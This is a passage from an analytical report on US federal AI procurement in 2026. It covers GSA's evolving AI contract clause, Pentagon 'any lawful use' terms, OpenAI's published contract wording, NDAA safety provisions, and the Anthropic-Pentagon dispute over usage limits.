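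M-26-04 brought back some disclosure, this time to address bias. Agencies must ask LLM vendors for their acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way to report bad outputs, and a model card or similar document describing how the model works and what its developer tested. Some developers include tests for dangerous abilities in these documents, which may give an agency useful safety information, but a developer could leave those tests out and still comply. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes the December guidance as imposing obligations "on AI contractors", which is true only once an agency has written them into a contract.

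GSA also tried to cover future OMB memos. The March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have required contractors to implement new OMB directives on request, "to the maximum extent possible", throughout the contract. A future memo could then have applied to a vendor without a new clause. Depending on its priorities, an administration could have used this to demand more testing or fewer safeguards. The June revision still referred to M-25-21 "and successor requirements", but in a narrower term about the information a contractor must supply.

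### The March 2026 draft

GSA published the March draft in a routine update to its Schedule contracts rather than through formal rulemaking (Sheppard Mullin, *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts*, 2026). Vendors at first had two weeks to comment. The draft came soon after what Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) calls the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic". In that dispute, the Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for any lawful purpose.

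GSA wanted a similar right for civilian agencies. A contractor would have granted the government an irrevocable licence to use its AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. The system also would not have been allowed to refuse a request because of the "discretionary policies" of the contractor or the company that supplied the model.

Suppose a government scientist asked a model how a virus might become more infectious, and the developer's policy was to block such questions. No law requires that policy, so it is discretionary, and the contractor could not have relied on it. However, GSA added that contractors would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights. A developer could therefore probably have kept a refusal that the model learned in training, but would have had to switch off a separate filter that screened questions or answers. Many safeguards on advanced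 models are filters of this kind.

The draft also changed which terms would apply if two parts of a contract conflicted. Federal contracts for commercial products rank their parts in an order of precedence. The schedule of supplies and services, which lists what the government is buying, ranks highest, and a vendor's own terms rank well below it. GSA's clause would have counted as part of the schedule, so it would have overridden any conflicting usage limit in a developer's standard terms. According to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026), it would also have overridden terms of sale that the government had previously accepted.

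Under the draft, an agency and a contractor could still agree to revise several parts of the clause, including the licence, when the agency placed an order. An agency could therefore have kept a developer's usage limits, but the developer would have had to persuade each agency separately.

GSA also made the contractor responsible for every "Service Provider", meaning any company that directly or indirectly provided, operated or licensed the AI system. It banned AI components that foreign entities had made, developed or controlled. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins note in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) that the ban could have excluded even foreign open-source components.

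Contractors criticised the draft, as did groups that might have been expected to sympathise with the administration. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) warned that the draft had "serious deficiencies" that would undermine Trump's own AI policy. On 19 March GSA extended the comment period to 3 April and removed the clause from the coming Schedule update.

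### How the clause changed in June and October

GSA published a revised draft on 17 June. GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) described the draft as a way to gather feedback before a "deviation and/or formal rulemaking", though some law firms called it a proposed rule. A class deviation lets an agency depart from its published purchasing rules for a whole category of contracts without waiting for formal rulemaking.

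The June draft removed the terms that had most worried AI developers. The government's licence now covered only the purposes and scope of work in the contract, and only the product's commercially available features. The draft also dropped the ban on refusals. A contractor would have to "maximize" its use of American models but could include some foreign components. The contractor would get written notice of a problem and a chance to fix it before having to pay decommissioning costs.

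The neutrality terms became stricter, however. In March a contractor had to make "commercial efforts" to follow the unbiased AI principles, but in June it had to "ensure" that the model followed them. Pullin and colleagues warned that this could cause trouble for contractors whose suppliers build in content moderation or safety policies. They advised contractors to record cases in which models declined government questions. GSA had also removed the option to renegotiate the clause with each order, so any adjustment would need a contracting officer's written permission.

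GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. On 28 September it issued the final clause as a class deviation, effective 19 October, as Will reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). Contracting officers could use the clause immediately in new contracts and decide whether to seek changes to existing ones. GSA planned to add the clause to the Schedule contracts on 6 November, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The clause stays in force as policy until GSA withdraws it or replaces it through formal rulemaking, for which GSA has given no date.

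The main terms changed as follows:

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | All contracts for "AI capabilities" | Contracts in which an LLM processes government data, except common commercial products and incidental uses | Purchases in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data, including office software |
| Companies that supply the contractor | The contractor answers for all of them | Four types of supplier, each with its own clause | The clause passes to subcontractors that handle government data |
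| Neutrality and accuracy | "Commercial efforts" to follow the unbiased AI principles | The contractor must "ensure" the model follows them | "Reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective |
| Decommissioning costs | "Reasonable" costs, no cap | Each contracting officer sets a cap | Cap of 25% of the affected order |
| Government may suspend use | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |
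| Notice of weaker safeguards | Within 7 days, if the change affects lawful use or the quality of outputs | Within 7 days | Within 7 days, for material changes |

Several of the final changes match what industry asked for. In its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade association of government contractors, objected that no current LLM can always be truthful, and GSA now requires only reasonable efforts. The association complained that bidders could not judge their risk while the cap on decommissioning costs was blank, and GSA filled it in. It also objected to reporting every minor breach of the clause within 72 hours, and contractors now must report only material ones.

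Because the cap is a percentage of the order's value, a contractor would owe very little on a cheap order. The cap would be $500,000 on a $2 million order but 25 cents on a $1 order, which is what OpenAI offered to charge each federal agency for a year of ChatGPT Enterprise in 2025.

GSA rejected some of the contractors' requests. The association had asked it to exempt AI features in all commercial products, but the final clause expressly covers document and productivity tools with AI in them. The government also no longer has to lift a model's suspension when the contractor fixes the problem. Palantir, a data analysis company with many government contracts, had asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

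Civil liberties groups were relieved when GSA removed the ban on building in ideological judgments and most references to the unbiased AI principles, but they were still wary of the neutrality terms. Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026) quotes Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, as saying that the changes reflected "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said could mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the shorter version left less room for officials to put political pressure on vendors, but that they could still use the accuracy terms to do so.

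The final clause keeps the order of precedence, so it overrides conflicting company policies and terms of service, including terms that a user accepts by clicking a button, as Wiley notes. This matters less for safety than it did in March, because the June draft had already dropped the duty that conflicted most directly with developers' usage limits.

### Who owes the duty when a reseller sells the model

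Many agencies buy AI from a reseller or from a company that builds a product on another company's model. The seller signs the government contract, but the laboratory that trained the model decides how the model behaves. Procurement lawyers deal with this through flow-down, in which the main contractor copies certain duties from its government contract into its contracts with suppliers.

Suppose a reseller sells the Department of Agriculture a chatbot that runs on an AI laboratory's model. The laboratory later updates the model and loosens a safeguard against writing malicious code. Someone should tell the department about the change within seven days.

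Under the March draft, that duty would have fallen on the reseller, which was responsible for the laboratory's compliance with the whole clause. The department could have held the reseller responsible even if the laboratory had never told the reseller about the update. The reseller could have recovered its losses from the laboratory only if the contract between them allowed it.

In June, GSA tried to reach the laboratory more directly by defining four roles, each with its own flow-down clause: the developer that trains the model, the operator that hosts it, the integrator that adapts it for a particular use, and the service provider that delivers the finished product. The reseller could put the developer's clause into its contract with the laboratory, or ask the laboratory to sign a statement that it had met the requirements.

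According to the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, neither option would work in practice. Large AI developers sell on standard terms that small customers cannot negotiate, and they do not write individual compliance statements for each government contract. A reseller might not learn of the update unless the developer published release notes. The seven-day period in the June draft began when the contractor identified the change, so a reseller that did not know about the update might not have been in breach, and the department would not have known about it either.

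GSA dropped the four roles from the final clause. A supplier now counts as a subcontractor only if it processes, transmits or handles government data. If the laboratory runs the model on its own servers, those servers process the department's questions, so the reseller has to pass the clause down to the laboratory. If the laboratory gives the reseller a copy to run on the reseller's machines, the laboratory never handles the data and the clause does not apply to it. The same is true of a developer that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download.

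| Where the model runs | Reseller's duties | Laboratory's duties |
|---|---|---|
| On the laboratory's servers | Owes the whole clause to the department and must pass it down | Owes the duties it accepts to the reseller |
| On the reseller's servers | Owes the whole clause to the department | None under the clause |

The rule follows an argument that Nvidia made over the summer: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." This is a sensible way to protect data, since a company that never receives the department's records cannot leak them. It makes much less sense for safety, because the laboratory decided what the model learned, tested it for dangerous abilities and chose its safeguards, wherever the model runs.

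Even when the laboratory accepts the clause, it normally owes its duties to the reseller, because the department has no contract with the laboratory. The reseller, as the main contractor, must use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors and remains responsible for carrying out the clause. If the laboratory hides a change, the department has to pursue the reseller, which must then decide whether to sue a supplier its business may depend on.

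The trade association suggested a simpler approach, in which GSA could negotiate terms with the leading AI developers itself and publish a list of approved companies. The association likes this approach because it would relieve resellers of a burden, but it would also give the government a direct promise from the company that trains the model. That company would then give the seven-day notice when it made a change.

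### What the clause does about severe risks

Most of GSA's clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems*, is about protecting government data. Contractors may not train models on that data, and the June draft required them to keep it separate from other customers' data and delete it at the end of the contract. Other terms deal with foreign control of suppliers or with accuracy and bias. Few of the terms could help with severe risks, such as a model that enables a major cyberattack or helps someone make a biological weapon.

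The seven-day notice is the most useful of these terms. A contractor must report a material change that reduces a model's "safety guardrails or behavioral constraints". The drafts also required the contractor to explain the change, its purpose and how the contractor had evaluated it. The notice could give an agency information it would otherwise get only if the developer chose to publish it. But the notice can come after the change, and GSA did not say how much weaker a safeguard must be before the change counts as material. The duty covers only changes, so a developer that launches a model with poor safeguards and does not change them has nothing to report.

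The government can also run its own automated tests, including for safety, and can suspend a model at any time. An agency could use these powers to test for dangerous abilities and stop using a model that had them. That would protect the agency, but the developer could keep selling the same model to everyone else. Most civilian agencies also lack the specialists and classified knowledge needed for such tests. CAISI could run these tests for them, but the clause does not require agencies to ask it.

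For the 72-hour incident rule in the drafts, GSA used the definition of an incident in federal information security law, which concerns threats to information and computer systems. A contractor would have to report an incident if an AI agent broke into a government database, but probably not if the same model gave a user instructions for making a pathogen. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement noticed this gap and asked GSA to define AI incidents separately, though its main aim was to spare contractors duplicate reports.

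The penalties also reflected the priority GSA gave to neutrality. Under both the March and June drafts, a contractor would owe decommissioning costs if the government ended the contract because the model broke the unbiased AI principles. GSA attached no such penalty to a failure to report weaker safeguards, so the government would have had to rely on its ordinary remedies.

One disclosure term could have discouraged safety work. Under the March draft, a contractor had to tell the government if it had modified its AI system to comply with a foreign or commercial "compliance or regulatory framework". The June draft kept a version of this requirement for foreign laws and policies and asked for 30 days' notice of such changes. These laws include the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks. The government has a legitimate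 interest in knowing whether a foreign state has influenced a model, and the term would not have made contractors undo their changes. But a company that strengthened a safeguard to satisfy European regulators might have had to report it to an American contracting officer, just as if it had weakened one.

The March draft did not require a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, bring in an outside auditor or delay a launch after a bad result. GSA's later changes moved further towards data protection. Since M-24-10 is no longer in force, no OMB memo discussed here tells agencies to ask for red-teaming results. An agency can still write such a term into a contract if the vendor agrees, but each contracting officer would have to think of, draft and negotiate it alone.

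## Safety terms and usage limits in defence contracts

The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, negotiates many of its own AI contracts, and GSA's clause does not apply to those. Some terms in these contracts are usage limits on the government, such as a ban on using a model to spy on Americans. Others are safety duties for the developer, such as testing a model before delivery, protecting it from theft or reporting incidents.

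Most of the public argument about defence contracts in 2026 concerned usage limits. These restrict what the customer does, so they cannot make the Accord or most earlier voluntary commitments binding, because those are about what developers themselves do. Usage limits and developers' safety duties are also hard to enforce for different reasons. To enforce a usage limit, a developer has to find out what analysts are doing on a classified network and then confront its own customer. To enforce a safety duty, the Pentagon has to find out what is happening inside the company.

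### How the Pentagon buys AI

Each side's rights depend partly on how the Pentagon buys the model. Jessica Tillipman, the procurement law scholar, describes the main routes in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*

| Route | Usage limits on the government | Safety duties on the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial purchase (FAR Part 12) | The developer's standard terms are the starting point | Little beyond what is customary in the market, unless the developer agrees |
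| Negotiated purchase (FAR Part 15) | Open to negotiation | Open to negotiation, with standard FAR clauses as a base |
| Other transaction agreement | Whatever the parties negotiate | Whatever the parties negotiate |
| Purchase through another company's product | Whatever that company's contract with the government contains | Whatever that company passes down to the developer |

In a commercial purchase, the government buys a product on roughly the terms other customers get. If the Pentagon wants broader rights than a developer's acceptable use policy allows, the developer has to agree and may charge more. The Pentagon would also have to bargain for safety terms, such as a right to audit the developer or a promise to report dangerous capabilities, because software companies do not normally offer these to customers.

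Other transaction agreements suit unusual safety duties, but they will have no term on testing unless one side raises it. A negotiated purchase under Part 15 also allows tailored terms, although agencies often avoid it for AI because it is slow.

The Pentagon also gets models through other companies' products. In July 2025 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) listed several, including the Maven Smart System, a military data platform, and an Army service powered by the company Ask Sage. When a developer supplies a model this way, the developer's usage limits bind the Pentagon only if the platform company's government contract includes them. Otherwise the developer can complain to the platform company but usually has no claim against the Pentagon.

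When a developer supplies its model through a platform company, the Pentagon has to impose safety duties on the platform company, which must then pass them down to the developer. Congress restricted this in the defence law for fiscal year 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, the Pentagon must list its defence-specific clauses for commercial purchases, and it may not require contractors to pass defence-specific clauses that are not on the list down to commercial subcontractors. A new AI safety clause would therefore have to be on that list to reach a developer that sells its model commercially through another company.

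### The July 2025 awards and the "any lawful use" order

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. A ceiling is the most the Pentagon can spend, so no company was guaranteed the full amount. The companies were to develop "agentic" systems, which carry out tasks in several steps with limited supervision. *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025) reports that the awards ran for two years.

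CDAO called the awards contracts, but in Washington Technology, Tillipman identifies them as other transaction agreements. The announcement did not mention any usage limits or safety duties.

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026) requiring the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

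Like an OMB memo, this order binds officials, not companies. A developer could refuse to give up the usage limits in an existing contract, but it then risked losing future work. The order is also in tension with the Pentagon's preference for buying on standard commercial terms, because it calls for rights that those terms don't include.

According to Defense One (2026), a military use of AI would in practice have to meet only the legal standard that applies to force in general, rather than a higher one for AI. The government's main argument for this is that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces can carry out. Commanders also can't easily plan around a supplier's policy that might change. The main argument against it is that the law has large gaps. Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out in a letter to Hegseth that no law prohibits the department from using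 lethal autonomous weapons in war, and that the department regularly buys large commercial datasets containing Americans' personal information (Warren, 2026).

An "any lawful use" term in a Pentagon contract does not by itself remove safety duties. A developer could accept the term and still promise to test its model thoroughly. But other parts of Hegseth's strategy could reduce testing. He wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a "primary procurement criterion". He listed testing and certification policies among the possible "blockers" to fast deployment, and created a board that could waive any requirement not set by statute. He also wrote that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment".

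A developer that needed six weeks to test a model for military use would therefore be at a disadvantage unless it started before the public release. The Pentagon could have avoided this by counting the 30 days from the end of testing.

### OpenAI's published terms

OpenAI agreed to an "all lawful purposes" term in late February 2026, hours after the Pentagon moved to blacklist Anthropic. It published part of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). On 2 March, after several days of criticism, it added wording about surveillance.

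| Subject | February wording | March addition |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | "All lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law, operational requirements and established safety protocols | None |
| Autonomous weapons | The model will not "independently direct" them where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control" | None |
| Other high-stakes decisions | The model will not take over decisions that need a human's approval under the same authorities | None |
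| Surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information, "as consistent with these authorities" | No intentional "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", including with commercially acquired personal data |
| Domestic policing | Only as the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of troops to enforce domestic law, and other laws permit | None |

OpenAI also described three "red lines", which are broader than the contract wording. One prohibits using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but the contract prohibits this only where another rule already requires human control. Another prohibits "high-stakes automated decisions", such as social credit systems, but the contract covers only decisions for which existing rules require human approval. The red lines are OpenAI's own policy, so if the Pentagon crosses one, it breaks the contract only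 if the contract also forbids that use.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a further limit that is not in the published wording: the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said that serving them would require "a follow-on modification" to the contract, while OpenAI's page refers to "a new agreement". OpenAI would normally have to consent to either. It matters more whether the limit is in the contract at all, and The Intercept (2026) noted that outsiders could not check because OpenAI had not released the full text. If an official without contracting authority gave the assurance outside the contract, the *Merrill* rule would make it very hard to enforce.

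### What "consistent with applicable law" adds

The government has to follow the law whether or not a contract requires it. A term that permits only lawful uses therefore adds no new limit on what the government may do. The same is true of a term that forbids a use only "where law, regulation, or Department policy" already forbids it.

The wording on autonomous weapons shows how little such a term may cover. The main policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service has explained that this does not mean manual control. A person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. If a commander sent a group of drones into a defined area and an OpenAI model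 picked their targets, OpenAI might argue that the model was directing autonomous weapons. The Pentagon could reply that the commander had exercised the required judgment and that no policy "requires human control" of each strike.

According to the blog essay *All Lawful Use*, Pentagon policy appears to be the only regulation specific to autonomous weapons, so the Pentagon can change the rules that limit it. Basumallik and colleagues report that on 5 June Trump ordered Hegseth to update the directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days.

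OpenAI says its contract deals with this problem by referring to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so the Pentagon must keep to the current standards even if it later relaxes them. That would be a real limit, because the contract would still prohibit a use that a revised directive had made lawful.

Tillipman found only limited support for that reading in the published wording. The contract gives the directive's date, 25 January 2023, which suggests the parties had a particular version in mind. But that date appears in a sentence about testing weapons before deployment, while the sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" with no date. The years in "National Security Act of 1947" and the "FISA Act of 1978", a law on foreign intelligence surveillance, are part of the statutes' names, and Congress has amended both many times. OpenAI may have clearer language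 in the unpublished part of the contract. On the published wording alone, the Pentagon would have a good argument that the human-control limit changes whenever its policy does.

Repeating the law in a contract can still be useful because it gives the developer a claim of its own. If the Pentagon used a model for an unconstitutional search, OpenAI generally couldn't sue on behalf of the people searched, but it could claim that the Pentagon had broken the contract, as Tillipman explains in Washington Technology. OpenAI says it could then terminate the contract. How easily it could do so depends on terms it has not published, such as the notice period and whether the Pentagon gets a chance to fix the problem. Standard FAR contracts require a contractor to keep working while a dispute is pending. If OpenAI's agreement has a similar clause, the company might have to keep supplying the model while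 arguing that the Pentagon was misusing it.

The March addition on surveillance goes furthest beyond existing law. US agencies can often buy personal data, such as phone locations, that they would need a warrant to demand from a phone company. Under the new wording, the department "understands" the limit to cover deliberate tracking of Americans with purchased data, even if the purchase was legal. An analyst who used the model to track a particular American's movements with such data would probably break the contract.

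However, the addition has two weak points. First, it covers only "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking. If an analyst searched a city's phone records for a foreign spy, the model might process the movements of thousands of Americans, and the Pentagon could call this incidental. Warren asked Hegseth in July whether the contracts allowed exactly this. Second, the addition begins "consistent with applicable laws". OpenAI could read this as an explanation that the law also forbids such surveillance, while the Pentagon could read it as a condition limiting the ban to what the law already forbids. The explicit mention of purchased data favours OpenAI's reading, since it would have very little effect under the Pentagon's.

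A limit that did not depend on other law would be simpler. For example, the parties could agree that "the Department will not use the model to analyse location data about people in the United States". A court could apply that sentence without deciding what the Fourth Amendment permits. The January order told officials to avoid this kind of term.

### Safeguards that the developer controls

OpenAI argues that its technical safeguards protect its red lines better than a usage policy alone. It keeps the models in the cloud and does not install them on "edge devices", hardware in the field such as drones. It runs programs called classifiers, which check how people are using the model and which OpenAI can update. OpenAI staff with security clearances help with the deployment.

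These measures avoid some of the problems with written limits. A classifier can stop a forbidden request before harm occurs, whereas a contract claim usually comes afterwards. OpenAI does not have to persuade a judge, and it has some chance of noticing misuse on a network that outsiders cannot see.

A classifier often cannot detect the purpose of a request. Suppose an analyst uploads a list of phone locations and asks which phones visited the same building twice. The request looks much the same whether the phones belong to foreign soldiers or American protesters. OpenAI's cleared staff might be able to find out, but the company has not published what they are allowed to see or whether they can stop a use they object to.

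Keeping the model in the cloud also leaves some military uses open. OpenAI says that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device, which is plausible for a drone that must keep working after it loses its connection. But a model in a data centre could still choose targets and send them to a weapon over a network. Hegseth's strategy includes a project to develop AI agents for tasks "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it.

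The contract and the safeguards could also conflict. The Pentagon may use the model for "all lawful purposes", while OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over its safeguards. If a classifier blocked a lawful request, the Pentagon might demand that OpenAI remove the classifier. Tillipman notes that whether OpenAI would have to comply depends on unpublished wording. She also finds it somewhat ironic that the Pentagon objected to letting Anthropic restrict its use of AI, then apparently gave OpenAI considerable control in practice.

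OpenAI's full discretion over its safeguards also allows it to weaken them. The published wording does not require it to keep its classifiers running, maintain their accuracy or tell the Pentagon when it changes them. Under new leadership or commercial pressure, OpenAI could loosen the safeguards without breaking any published term. To make the safeguards binding, the contract would have to require OpenAI to maintain them, not just allow it to run them.

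A developer also has a harder time keeping technical control when another company delivers the model. If a defence firm runs a copy on its own classified servers, the developer may not be able to update the classifiers or see how people use the model. The developer then has to rely on the refusals it trained into the model and on the defence firm's promises.

### The classified-network agreements of May 2026

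On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI products on its classified networks. Army Times' *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (2026) named seven companies: SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Reflection, an AI start-up. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* now lists an eighth, Oracle.

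The eight companies do not all supply the same thing. OpenAI and Google train leading models, while Amazon Web Services and Oracle are known mainly for renting out computing power. Reflection had not yet publicly released a model when Warren wrote her letter in July. A duty to test for dangerous capabilities would suit a model developer, but a company that only hosts models could do more about security and access records.

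The Department of War described the purpose as "lawful operational use" and gave no other terms. It did not say whether any company had kept a usage limit or accepted a safety duty, or whether OpenAI's agreement had the same wording as in March.

On 6 July Warren asked Hegseth for the full text of all eight agreements. She also asked whether the terms were identical, whether the Pentagon had offered any company narrower language than it offered Anthropic, and what safeguards it had agreed to on surveillance and autonomous weapons. She set a deadline of 20 July and wrote that the Pentagon had not answered earlier requests from Congress for such details.

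Some secrecy is reasonable, because an adversary could learn from contract terms what the armed forces use AI for. But publishing a general ban on domestic surveillance, or a duty to report the theft of model weights, would reveal little. OpenAI published its surveillance wording without any obvious harm to national security.

Tillipman calls this way of making rules "regulation by contract" and warns in George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) that it may be a poor way to govern surveillance, autonomous weapons and the oversight of intelligence agencies. The public can read a legislature's rules and opponents can argue against them, but the two parties to a private negotiation may both prefer terms that avoid trouble, and the people under surveillance have no part in it.

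### Safety duties in the annual defence bill

Congress sets defence policy each year through the National Defense Authorization Act. Because the Act nearly always passes, members attach rules to it that might fail as separate bills. Basumallik and colleagues describe two provisions in the Act for fiscal year 2026 that could lead to safety duties in contracts.

Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to develop security standards for AI systems, covering threats such as dishonest employees, tampering and corrupted training data. The Pentagon must then change its supplement to the FAR, "or take other similar action", so that the standards apply to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI. In 2023 several developers promised the Biden administration they would protect unreleased model weights from theft. Section 1513 could make part of that promise binding on any of them that sells to the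 Pentagon. But Congress also told the Pentagon to weigh security against the drawbacks of slowing AI down, and weeks after the Act became law, Hegseth issued a strategy that put speed first.

Section 1533 makes the Pentagon responsible for testing. By June 2027, a team led by the CDAO must produce a standard framework for assessing AI models, including testing procedures and the documents developers should provide. The Pentagon must assess its major AI systems by January 2028. It will probably need contract terms that give it access to developers' documents, since it cannot assess how a company trained a model from the finished product alone.

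Both dates are late for a technology that changes several times a year. The definition of a "major" system also excludes systems with fewer than 500 users a year and those used only for research or testing. A small intelligence unit could therefore use the most powerful model in the department without triggering the required assessment. However, Hegseth's board cannot waive these duties, because they come from a statute.

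Congress began work on the next Act in 2026. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. The Senate committee's draft has the more detailed rules on autonomous weapons. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the main requirements:

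- Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down.
- The system must keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.
- The Pentagon's operational testing office must check that systems work in realistic conditions.
- The Pentagon must keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.
- Nobody may use AI to make the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

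These duties fall on the Pentagon, but it could meet some of them only with suppliers' help. It can't keep records of how a model chose a target, for example, unless the developer or the company that builds the weapon makes the system produce them. Contracting officers would have to turn the requirement into a specification. The Pentagon's budget request would also cut the testing office's funding by two-thirds, which might weaken testing.

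The draft would also narrow what "any lawful use" permits. If Congress bans the use of AI to launch nuclear weapons, every contract with an "any lawful use" term will exclude that use without being amended. This is an advantage of tying contracts to the law, at least when Congress makes the law stricter. The draft would not help much with domestic surveillance, on which the Arms Control Association found the committee's text less specific than several Democratic senators' bills. It also leaves out a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in the U.S. Senate's *S. 4656* (2026).

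Several other sections of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) deal directly with AI suppliers. Section 1634 covers "insider threat reporting and voluntary guidance" for large AI contractors, and section 1654 covers "biosecurity procurement requirements" for certain AI models. A biosecurity requirement would be the first of the purchasing rules described so far to address a severe risk from the model itself, regardless of how the buyer used it.

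## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic was already supplying AI to the Pentagon when Hegseth ordered in January 2026 that every AI contract include "any lawful use" language. Anthropic's terms forbade using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons can kill without human involvement. When Anthropic refused to drop these limits, the government labelled it a supply chain risk and told every federal agency to stop using Claude. One court has since struck down the label under one statute, and another court has upheld it under a different one.

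### The limits and the failed negotiation

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, on other companies' platforms. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial terms. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, for example, but always excluded the two forbidden uses.

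Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits. It could not read the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the model was running on the Pentagon's systems.

At first the Pentagon did not treat the limits as a danger. While they were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after an 18-month review and then, in July 2025, one of the $200 million agreements.

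That autumn the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every usage limit and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two exclusions. From December to early March, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

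Anthropic objected to the use of Claude in autonomous weapons mainly on technical grounds. It did not think Claude was reliable enough for lethal decisions, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, Amodei argued that AI allows things "that existing law was not written to address", so a promise to obey the law would not be enough. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

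The Pentagon mainly objected to letting a supplier forbid uses that the law allows. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that it wanted neither mass surveillance nor weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, supported the Pentagon's view in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), arguing that a vendor creates "operational uncertainty" if it keeps control over lawful military uses of an essential system.

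If the Pentagon really had no interest in either use, the two limits would have had little practical effect. But accepting them would have set a precedent for other suppliers, whose limits might have restricted the Pentagon more. Anthropic worried that once it accepted "all lawful uses", its protection would depend on laws and policies that the government could change.

Two incidents made the Pentagon more suspicious of Anthropic. One was a meeting on 4 December 2025 at which, according to Michael, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either limit. Anthropic was offering some flexibility, but Michael later said the company was demanding "an approval role in the operational decision chain".

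In the other incident, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Press reports in the court record linked the exchange to Palantir and the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the questioning raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation. A developer that cannot see how a customer uses its model has to ask, but the Pentagon treated the question as a warning sign.

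### The ultimatum and the designation

Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February 2026. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and did not suggest that its models were unsafe. But he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency.

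Hegseth also warned that the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. The 1950 law lets the president direct companies to put national defence orders first. This threat implied that the Pentagon could not do without Claude, which was hard to reconcile with the first threat's premise that Claude was too dangerous to use. The Pentagon carried out the first threat instead, so no court had to decide whether the government can use the Act to force a developer to drop a usage limit.

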